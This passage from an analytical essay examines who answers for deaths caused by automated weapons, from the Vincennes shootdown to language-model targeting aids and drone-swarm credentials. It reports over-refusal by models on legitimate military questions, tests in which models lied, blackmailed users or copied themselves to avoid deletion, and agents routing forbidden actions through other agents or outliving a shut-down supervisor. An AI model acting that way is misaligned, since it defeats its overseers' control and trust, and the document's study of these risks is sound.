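Mistaking the target does not always protect the people involved from conviction. In 2014 a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. Experts cited by Bode and Watts think the operators probably mistook the airliner for a military transport plane. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in obtaining and deploying the launcher, without establishing who had fired the missile. The men lacked the legal right to fight that the crew of a state's warship normally has, so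 shooting down even a military aircraft would have been a crime.

Officers often use "command responsibility" to mean that a commander answers for everything a unit does, but the criminal doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime. If no one on Vincennes committed a crime, Less could not be guilty of failing to prevent one. A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly liable, but that again requires proof of what the commander knew. The Cove warns that Australian commanders may have to answer for AI recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed". It proposes that after each such strike the unit record which model it used, how confident the model was and how staff checked the target. These records would help show whether the commander had been careful.

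Automation matters less when attributing an act to a state than when attributing it to anyone else. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, explain that under the international rules on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's armed forces is the state's conduct, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. Attribution is harder to prove if a state acts through a militia, because the claimant must then show that the state directed or controlled the operation.

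The claimant must also show that the state broke a rule. A mistake may not be unlawful if the army took all feasible precautions, so the case can depend on test results that only the army holds. The claimant then needs a court with jurisdiction. Nayak and colleagues looked at 11 cyber operations that investigators had attributed to states and found almost no compensation or legal consequences, even though technical attribution was comparatively strong. Their cases concern cyber weapons, but governments can avoid courts just as easily after a missile strike.

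**The manufacturer.** In *Nejad v. United States*, a parallel suit over Flight 655 in U.S. District Court, relatives named 12 contractors that had supplied the ship or its systems. With so many suppliers, it can be hard to show whose part caused the deaths. Even if a claimant finds the defect, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects contractors from some claims over designs that the government selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*. Broadly, this defence requires that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government didn't. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that the defence covers federal as well as state claims, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had argued for that result.

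If the Navy approved a screen layout that left out altitude and the contractor built it correctly, *Boyle* probably protects the contractor, even if the layout was a bad idea. A contractor that hid a known fault would have a much weaker defense under *Boyle*, but *Koohi* might still protect it if the deaths occurred in combat.

### The responsibility gap

All four routes failed to produce a finding of fault over Flight 655. Some philosophers think automated weapons could create a deeper problem, in which there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004 in an argument about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

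1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a death only if that person could control or foresee what caused it.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon cannot foresee everything it will attack.
3. The officer who sends it out cannot control or foresee its particular choice either.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. Therefore, when it attacks the wrong people, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.
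6. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
7. Therefore, it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Matthias's argument ends at the fifth step, and Sparrow adds the last two. In the case of Flight 655, investigators could identify the people involved, but those people's superiors decided that none of them was at fault. The gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe did not arise, because Aegis did not learn and Rogers chose to fire. So even when a weapon leaves no responsibility gap, families could still find that no one answers for the deaths.

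**One answer is to blame whoever deploys the weapon.** Officers usually know when they cannot predict what a weapon will attack, and can be blamed for using it anyway. Similarly, a gunner who fires into fog near a village is responsible for the result even without knowing where each shell will land. This is a strong answer to the third premise when the officer understands the risk. Sparrow objects that blaming the officer becomes unfair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. His objection is most persuasive when the officer had good reason to trust the weapon. But if testers or manufacturers gave false assurances about it, they are to blame. A true gap in responsibility remains only if everyone took proper care and the weapon still did something nobody could reasonably have expected. Such cases may exist, but they are closer to accidents than to crimes.

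Responsibility in war is usually shared, and each of the many people who contribute to an air strike can carry part of the blame. The Vincennes inquiry shows that sharing responsibility can also leave nobody held responsible. The air adviser trusted the crewmen's reports, Rogers trusted the adviser, and Less trusted Rogers. Fogarty and Crowe found each of them reasonable in doing so. That trust would have been harder to excuse if one named person had been required to compare the reports with the recorded altitude before the captain fired. Crowe recommended something like this, writing that an air warfare officer should confirm important reports as the captain approaches the firing point.

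**States could be made to pay without proof of fault.** The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would have to compensate people harmed by its autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a crime. Ordinary law already works this way for some dangerous activities, such as using explosives, where people may have to pay for the damage however careful they were. Families would not have to prove what a captain believed or obtain a weapon's source code, and a government that paid for every mistake would have a reason to buy safer weapons.

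The 1996 settlement had a similar result to a war tort, but it came almost eight years after the deaths, and the United States insisted that it owed nothing. A war tort would make payment a duty. The judges in *Koohi* had already raised the fair objection that it seems arbitrary to compensate people killed by a machine in error but not their neighbours killed by a lawful bomb. Crootof has since argued for compensating civilians harmed in war more generally, which answers the objection but makes the proposal far more expensive. A war tort would also require governments to accept a court or tribunal that could order them to pay.

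Exceptions could greatly weaken such a duty. Nayak and colleagues propose treaty language that makes a state responsible for an autonomous cyber weapon's actions even if no person chose the target. The state would not be responsible, however, if the weapon had scored highly enough for human control and the harm came from behaviour outside its programmed limits. Victims would then have no claim against the state when a well-supervised weapon malfunctioned, one of the cases where they would struggle most to find anyone else to blame.

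Compensation can't replace blame where someone deserves it. A rich government might treat the payments as a routine cost and leave a reckless commander in post.

### Tracking and tracing

Some philosophers would rather prevent the gap than fill it afterwards. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI* that the conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action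 if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that the person accepts as their own.

A weapon could meet both conditions while firing automatically, and it could fail the first even if its operator approves every shot.

The tracking test for the Vincennes is whether the ship would have acted differently if the aircraft had been a fighter on an attack run. The people who built and commanded the ship wanted it to destroy attackers and spare airliners. Aegis, the ship's computer system, recorded several facts that pointed to an airliner, including the steady climb and the civilian code. But the "system" being tested includes the crew, and as a whole it did not respond to those facts, because it treated the airliner as it would have treated a fighter.

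Crowe's defence of Rogers makes this failure look worse. He argued that the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report, because the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". He also doubted that the false altitude reports were decisive. If he was right, correcting the two worst errors would not have saved the passengers, because the ship's procedures treated an unidentified aircraft flying toward the ship as an enemy whether or not it was climbing. Crist, however, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", in which case better information could have saved them.

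The tracing condition is easier to satisfy. Rogers decided to fire, knew what the missiles would do and turned the key. Nayak and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the person the action is traced to must also have understood the system's capabilities. Rogers probably meets that too, although he did not normally read his own console and relied on operators he considered better trained for it. Investigators could also trace the missing altitude display to the people who designed and approved the screens.

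The shootdown largely passes the tracing test, yet nobody had to answer for it. Tracing identifies people to question but does not ensure that an independent body questions them. In 1988, everyone who reviewed the conduct of those involved belonged to the department that had sent the ship. The Geneva draft's call for a responsible chain of command has the same weakness, because each government would investigate its own forces.

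### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this the "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to a failed system similarly absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than their confusing equipment.

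The first reports on Vincennes fit her description. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the leaked findings blamed the sailors who had misread the data, not Aegis, whose reputation the Navy had feared for. Crowe said the system had performed as designed, which was true, but the Pentagon still decided to change the design. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays.

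In other ways the case is a poor example of a crumple zone. The sailors took the blame in the press but received no punishment, and some of their mistakes, such as the air adviser's failure to check his readout, were real. A better example is the Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted reprimanded over an unexpected launch in 2003. To decide whether someone deserves blame or is serving as a crumple zone, an investigator has to ask whether the person had accurate information, enough time to use it and a practical way to stop the shot.

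Elish's idea also shows a risk in rules that require a human in the loop. The operator a government assigns to satisfy such a rule might prevent very few mistakes, yet could be blamed for any that occur.

In January 2020 an Iranian Tor missile battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts note that a Tor can launch as little as eight seconds after identifying a target, and that Iran's air defences were on high alert after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Iranian leaders called the shootdown human error. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the battery's commander to 13 years in prison and gave several others shorter terms, but families' groups rejected the trial as a way to shield more senior officials. The commander may have deserved his sentence, but he had not made the decision to keep the airport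 open to passenger flights while missile crews nearby were expecting an attack.

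## Whether the kind of AI changes the problem

A contact mine, the Aegis computers on Vincennes and the Tor battery near Tehran are very different machines, but people argue about them in much the same way. They ask who set the weapon's rules, who switched it on, who could have stopped it and who should answer for the deaths. One explanation is that these arguments come from handing the use of force to any machine, so changing the technology can't end them.

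### The persistence argument

Step by step, the claim is this:

1. Someone must sometimes authorise force before knowing all the facts about the target, because an attack leaves too few seconds to decide or because no signal will reach the weapon.
2. That person has to leave an instruction, and no instruction covers every case.
3. Different people usually write the instruction, put it into effect and answer for the result.
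4. Somebody therefore has to settle which of them may decide what, including who decides the cases that the instruction missed.
5. None of this depends on what carries the instruction out, so the need to allocate authority persists under any technique.

Eisenhower's advance permission to use nuclear weapons fits every step, although generals would have carried it out.

Economists call the same difficulty the principal-agent problem, and some scholars, including Kolt in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), now apply it to AI. A principal, such as a shareholder, hands decisions to an agent, such as a manager, whose interests and knowledge differ from the principal's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the costs of this arrangement, following a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on giving assurances,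 and some decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. For a commander, these costs are roughly the operators who watch the weapon, the tests a supplier runs to vouch for it, and the attacks the commander would not have ordered.

A machine has no career to protect, but it may still not do what the principal wants, because the principal can't write the objective down completely. For example, software told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved. The machine may also act on information that the principal never sees and would have rejected.

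An instruction to a weapon, like a contract, can't list every contingency. Drawing on the economics of incomplete contracts, Park (2026) explains in *Behavioural feasible set* that much therefore depends on who has the right to decide what is left open. A builder and a client can meet and work out what to do about an unexpected pipe, but nobody can do that in the last seconds before a missile hits, so the weapon follows its default. Park also cites a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which tends to go to whoever controls the information. An officer who approves targets from a program's summary may have only formal authority.

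The argument proves that somebody must allocate authority, but not that an allocation that works for one machine will work for another. Its third step also isn't always true, since a ship's captain can write a doctrine statement, activate it and answer for it alone.

### Four systems and five powers

| Power | Contact mine | Rule-based air defence computer | Drone with a learned image classifier | Language model in targeting software |
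|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the rules | Designer sets the trigger, commander chooses the place | Engineers write the logic, crew enters conditions | Developers choose the training pictures, commander sets area and target type | Supplier trains the model, military staff write its instructions, each user words a request |
| Switch it on | Officer who orders the minelaying | Captain | Commander who launches it | Headquarters that installs it, then each user |
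| Approve or veto | Nobody, once a hull touches it | Operator, if there is time | Operator, while the link works | Officer who reviews its proposals |
| Modify | Nobody, unless a crew recovers it | Engineers, by rewriting a rule | Developers, by retraining | Supplier, or a customer with its own copy and the right to alter it |
| Hold to account | Superior, inquiry or court, using a chart of the minefield | The same bodies, using a log of the conditions met | The same bodies, using the picture and a confidence score | The same bodies, using a written explanation that may not reflect how the model reached its answer |

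A commander or headquarters always decides whether to put the system into use, whatever kind of AI it uses. Neural networks have not led to a new kind of court or relieved the officer who launches the weapon of responsibility.

Rule-setting changes much more. Two parties set the rules for a mine, while a language model's behaviour depends on its supplier, a military staff and whoever typed the question. A mine can hardly be modified once it is in the water, but the power to modify may be the most important of the five powers for a model that its supplier replaces every few months. Investigators also have less evidence to use, because they can't explain a mistake from a confidence score in the way they can from a log of conditions.

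Scharre divides control over an unsupervised machine into the ability to predict what it will do and the ability to correct it when it does something else. A mine is almost perfectly predictable, but nobody can correct it. A language model that proposes targets is much harder to predict, but a person may have hours to reject them. The drone can be the worst case, because its classifier is hard to predict and jamming can stop people from correcting the drone.

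*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a 2026 paper, defines delegated and autonomous agents in a way that favours the persistence argument. An artificial agent is delegated if someone retains the authority to revoke or override its goals, and autonomous if nobody does. The definition doesn't depend on who owns the agent or which AI technique it uses. But the authority to revoke is of little use unless someone can exercise it, and whether they can depends on the machine.

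### Testing a learned system

ARI makes the fullest case that the kind of AI matters. It accepts that autonomy in weapons is about half a century old, but argues that learned systems fail in new ways. Engineers wrote the rules in Aegis and Patriot, so they can trace why an input led to an output. A neural network is a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit a set of examples, so it has no rules written by engineers to trace.

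The number of possible inputs limits how thoroughly a system can be tested. The invented Aegis rule for automatic fire had five conditions, each of which a track either meets or doesn't, so there are 32 combinations. A crew could work through them in an afternoon and might notice that an airliner with a broken transponder meets all five conditions. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms. Testers can try only a sample of these, and the results hold only for conditions like those in the sample.

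Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier misidentifies 1 percent of vehicles on bare ground and 20 percent in snow. If 5 percent of the test pictures show snow, the measured error rate is about 2 percent. If a unit then takes the drone north in January, where snow covers 80 percent of the ground, the same program will misidentify about 16 percent of vehicles. Testers who anticipate snow can measure its effect separately. ARI is concerned about differences that nobody anticipated, because the program will still give confident answers and neither it nor the operator can reliably detect the problem.

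Weapons that follow written rules can also fail, as Patriot missile batteries did when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The bigger difference between written rules and learned classifiers is in how engineers correct them after a mistake. After a Patriot shot down a British Tornado, engineers could find the criteria that the aircraft had met and rewrite them. To correct a learned classifier, they would have to retrain it on new examples, which might also change how it classifies other objects, and then test it again.

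Updating a weapon's AI model creates a legal problem as well as a technical one. International law requires states to review new weapons before using them, but if developers retrain the model after the review, the lawyers haven't examined the new version. The Geneva draft partly addresses this by requiring human involvement before a weapon significantly changes its own mission through learning.

ARI wants Congress to require a certificate of robustness and explainability before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a document listing the training data, known failures and suitable uses. The document can't include failures that nobody has found, but a commander could still learn from it that a classifier's training data included no pictures of snow.

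### Refusals and slanted advice

Unlike an air defence computer, a large language model may refuse to answer a question about explosives. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate military questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Rates of outright refusal were as high as 98.2 percent, and rates of evasive answers as high as 21.3 percent. Developers can remove most of this behaviour with little loss of the model's other military skills, so whoever can modify the model can decide whether to keep its refusals.

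A soldier who refuses an order can explain why, and a superior or a court can judge the reason. A model's refusal usually reflects a choice its supplier made months earlier about which kinds of questions it should answer. The refusal may stop an unlawful request, or it may leave a medic without an answer about blast injuries.

Suppliers can also influence advice without any refusal. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment, the training that steers a model toward values its developer has chosen. The aligned version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. Park's mathematics suggests why. If p is the probability that a model favours its usual option, the smallest shift that could reverse its preference is

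−½ ln[4p(1 − p)]

The shift needed is 0.51 for a model that favours the option 90 percent of the time and 1.61 for one that favours it 99 percent of the time, about three times as much. Park calls the result "stacked delegation", because an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside company has already set. The experiments concerned business decisions, so they show only that a military user could inherit a supplier's priorities in this way.

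In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026), Scharre adds that language models invent facts and tend to flatter their users, and might give analysts whatever confirms their existing view of an enemy. In tests, some have also lied to users, blackmailed them or copied themselves to avoid deletion. Scharre calls such scheming "a new kind of insider threat". This ability to mislead operators may be the clearest difference from earlier weapons such as mines, though the evidence for deliberate scheming comes from tests, not military use.

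### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

A commander who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it behaved under one. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and won none of its matches against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its matches. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached that level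 twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated a lesser choice.

None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at low stakes, but once the crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. It was deceiving an opponent in a game that allowed deception, which is different from deceiving its own side.

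Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested whether a model gives the same advice when asked the same question again. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. A model that gave its usual answer to each question 84 percent of the time would give five matching answers about that often. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 percent across models.

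Some of this variation comes from the method. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that lets a model vary its answers. A military user could choose a setting that reduces this variation, but that would make the advice more consistent, not better. Wording also affects the answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) finds that some models recommend a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

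Earlier models also escalated. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wargame in which eight simulated nations, each run by a language model, escalated unpredictably over 14 days. None of these experiments put a model in charge of a real weapon, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that an officer deciding whether to rely on a model's advice would be less able to predict what it will recommend, and prediction is the first of Scharre's two abilities. The officer would keep the second as long as a person has time to reject the advice.

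### When machines pass tasks to machines

On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. A Navy SEAL who helps run the programme said it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations", according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). With a large fleet, though, software has to turn the operator's general order into tasks for each vehicle.

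Language models can already do some of the work of controlling drones. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested six models on four drone missions stated in ordinary language, and concluded that reliable flight needs a separate layer of software between the model and the drones. In such a system, the user states a purpose, the model makes a plan, and other programs carry it out, so a mistake in an attack could start at any of these stages.

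*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures of authority between software agents. In the first, an agent that lacks permission to do something asks an agent that has it, which treats the request as a proper order. For example, a scout drone that isn't allowed to attack could get an armed drone to attack for it. In the second, someone shuts down a supervising agent, but its helpers keep running.

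Neither failure is new. People also get around rules by asking a colleague with the right key, and a unit may fight on after its headquarters has surrendered. But a program can create helpers faster than anyone can count them, so a commander can't track who has authority by remembering who reports to whom.

### A credential that can only narrow

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Each AI agent would carry a signed digital credential stating what it may do and which person or organisation is legally responsible for it. An agent could pass authority to another only through a new credential, which could narrow the original permissions but not widen them. Software outside the agent's control would check each action against the credential before the agent took it. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes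 the same narrowing rule, along with limits on how many times agents may pass a task on and permissions that apply only under stated conditions.

Suppose a commander sends a group of drones to look for artillery. A coordinating program divides the work and gives one drone its share.

| Limit | Commander's order | Coordinating program | One drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 10 km square | Northern half | 2 km square in the northern half |
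| Time | 14:00 to 16:00 | 14:00 to 15:30 | 14:20 to 14:50 |
| Targets | Artillery and armoured vehicles | Artillery | Self-propelled guns |
| Attacks | 6 | 6 | 1 |

If A₀, A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions permitted to the commander, the program and the drone, the rule is

A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

At 14:25 the drone finds a gun 300 metres outside its square, and the check stops it from attacking. The coordinating program may issue a new credential if the gun is in the northern half, but only the commander can permit an attack in the southern half. If the scout drone asks for an attack, the armed drone should refuse, because the scout has no such authority to pass on.

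At 14:30 the commander sees refugees on a road and cancels the mission. That cancels every credential derived from the order, so the coordinating program's helpers would have no valid permission after it was shut down. But if an enemy is jamming the drone, the drone can't receive the cancellation, and its credential stays valid for another 20 minutes. Credentials that expire after five minutes would reduce the danger, but an enemy could then disarm any drone by jamming it for five minutes.

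At 14:40 the drone's classifier mistakes a tractor with a long trailer for a self-propelled gun. The tractor is inside the square, the time is right, the label is on the list and the drone still has its one attack, so every check passes. The credential proves that the drone had permission to attack a self-propelled gun, but nothing in the scheme can check whether the classifier identified the target correctly.

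Narrowing each credential doesn't limit the total either. Ten drones with one attack each would each be within the limit of six, but together they could make ten attacks. Blycha and colleagues therefore add limits for the whole group. Where jamming prevents the drones from keeping a common count, the program would have to share out the six attacks before launch, leaving four drones unable to attack.

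The scheme would help most after a mistake, because investigators could see who gave which permission and when. But Blycha and colleagues concede that bad drafting could do more harm than good, that a recorded approval doesn't show that anyone thought about it, and that the commander and legal officer must still judge whether an attack is lawful. *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives* (Devitt, 2023) also proposes basing responsibility on explicit instructions given in advance, but leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for that. Blycha and colleagues have not yet published a formal proof of the narrowing rule or results from their simulations, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper. They also invite commercial enquiries from governments, so they have an interest in the idea's success.

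They compare the scheme's requirement that several officers approve certain attacks to a bronze tally from the ancient Chinese state of Qin. A commander who wanted to mobilise 50 or more armoured troops had to match his half of the tally with the ruler's, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire. The rule thus combined a second key with advance permission, both of which were later applied to missiles. In another case they cite, a general named Jin Bi received an order with a matching tally but doubted it because the circumstances seemed wrong. A prince had had the tally stolen, so a drone that checked only whether its credential was valid would have obeyed an unauthorised order.

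### Would a more accurate machine remove the problem?

Scharre accepts that autonomous systems may do better than people in normal conditions, although they can fail badly outside the conditions they were built for. Where they do better, requiring a person to approve each attack could lead to more deaths. Suppose people choose the wrong target in 5 percent of attacks and a machine does so in 1 percent. A force that makes 100 attacks a day would cut its mistakes from five a day to one by using the machine. But if the machine's speed led the force to make 1,000 attacks a day, it would make ten mistakes a day. Those mistakes might also happen at the same time, because the drones share software.

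If the machine never mistook one object for another, nobody would need to check its identifications. Much of the case for human approval would then disappear, particularly if the alternative is the kind of badly trained crew Hawley described. A person might still need a veto for other reasons, such as a ceasefire that began a minute ago.

People would still need to hold the other four powers. Someone has to decide what the machine may attack, because recognising a tank perfectly doesn't settle whether to destroy one that is retreating. Someone has to decide whether to switch it on. Someone has to control changes to its software, which would matter more than before, because a machine that people had stopped checking would carry out a malicious change as accurately as a legitimate one. And someone has to hold people to account, including for orders that the machine followed correctly. If a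 commander ordered it to attack a village, it would do so accurately, and there would be no crew to refuse.
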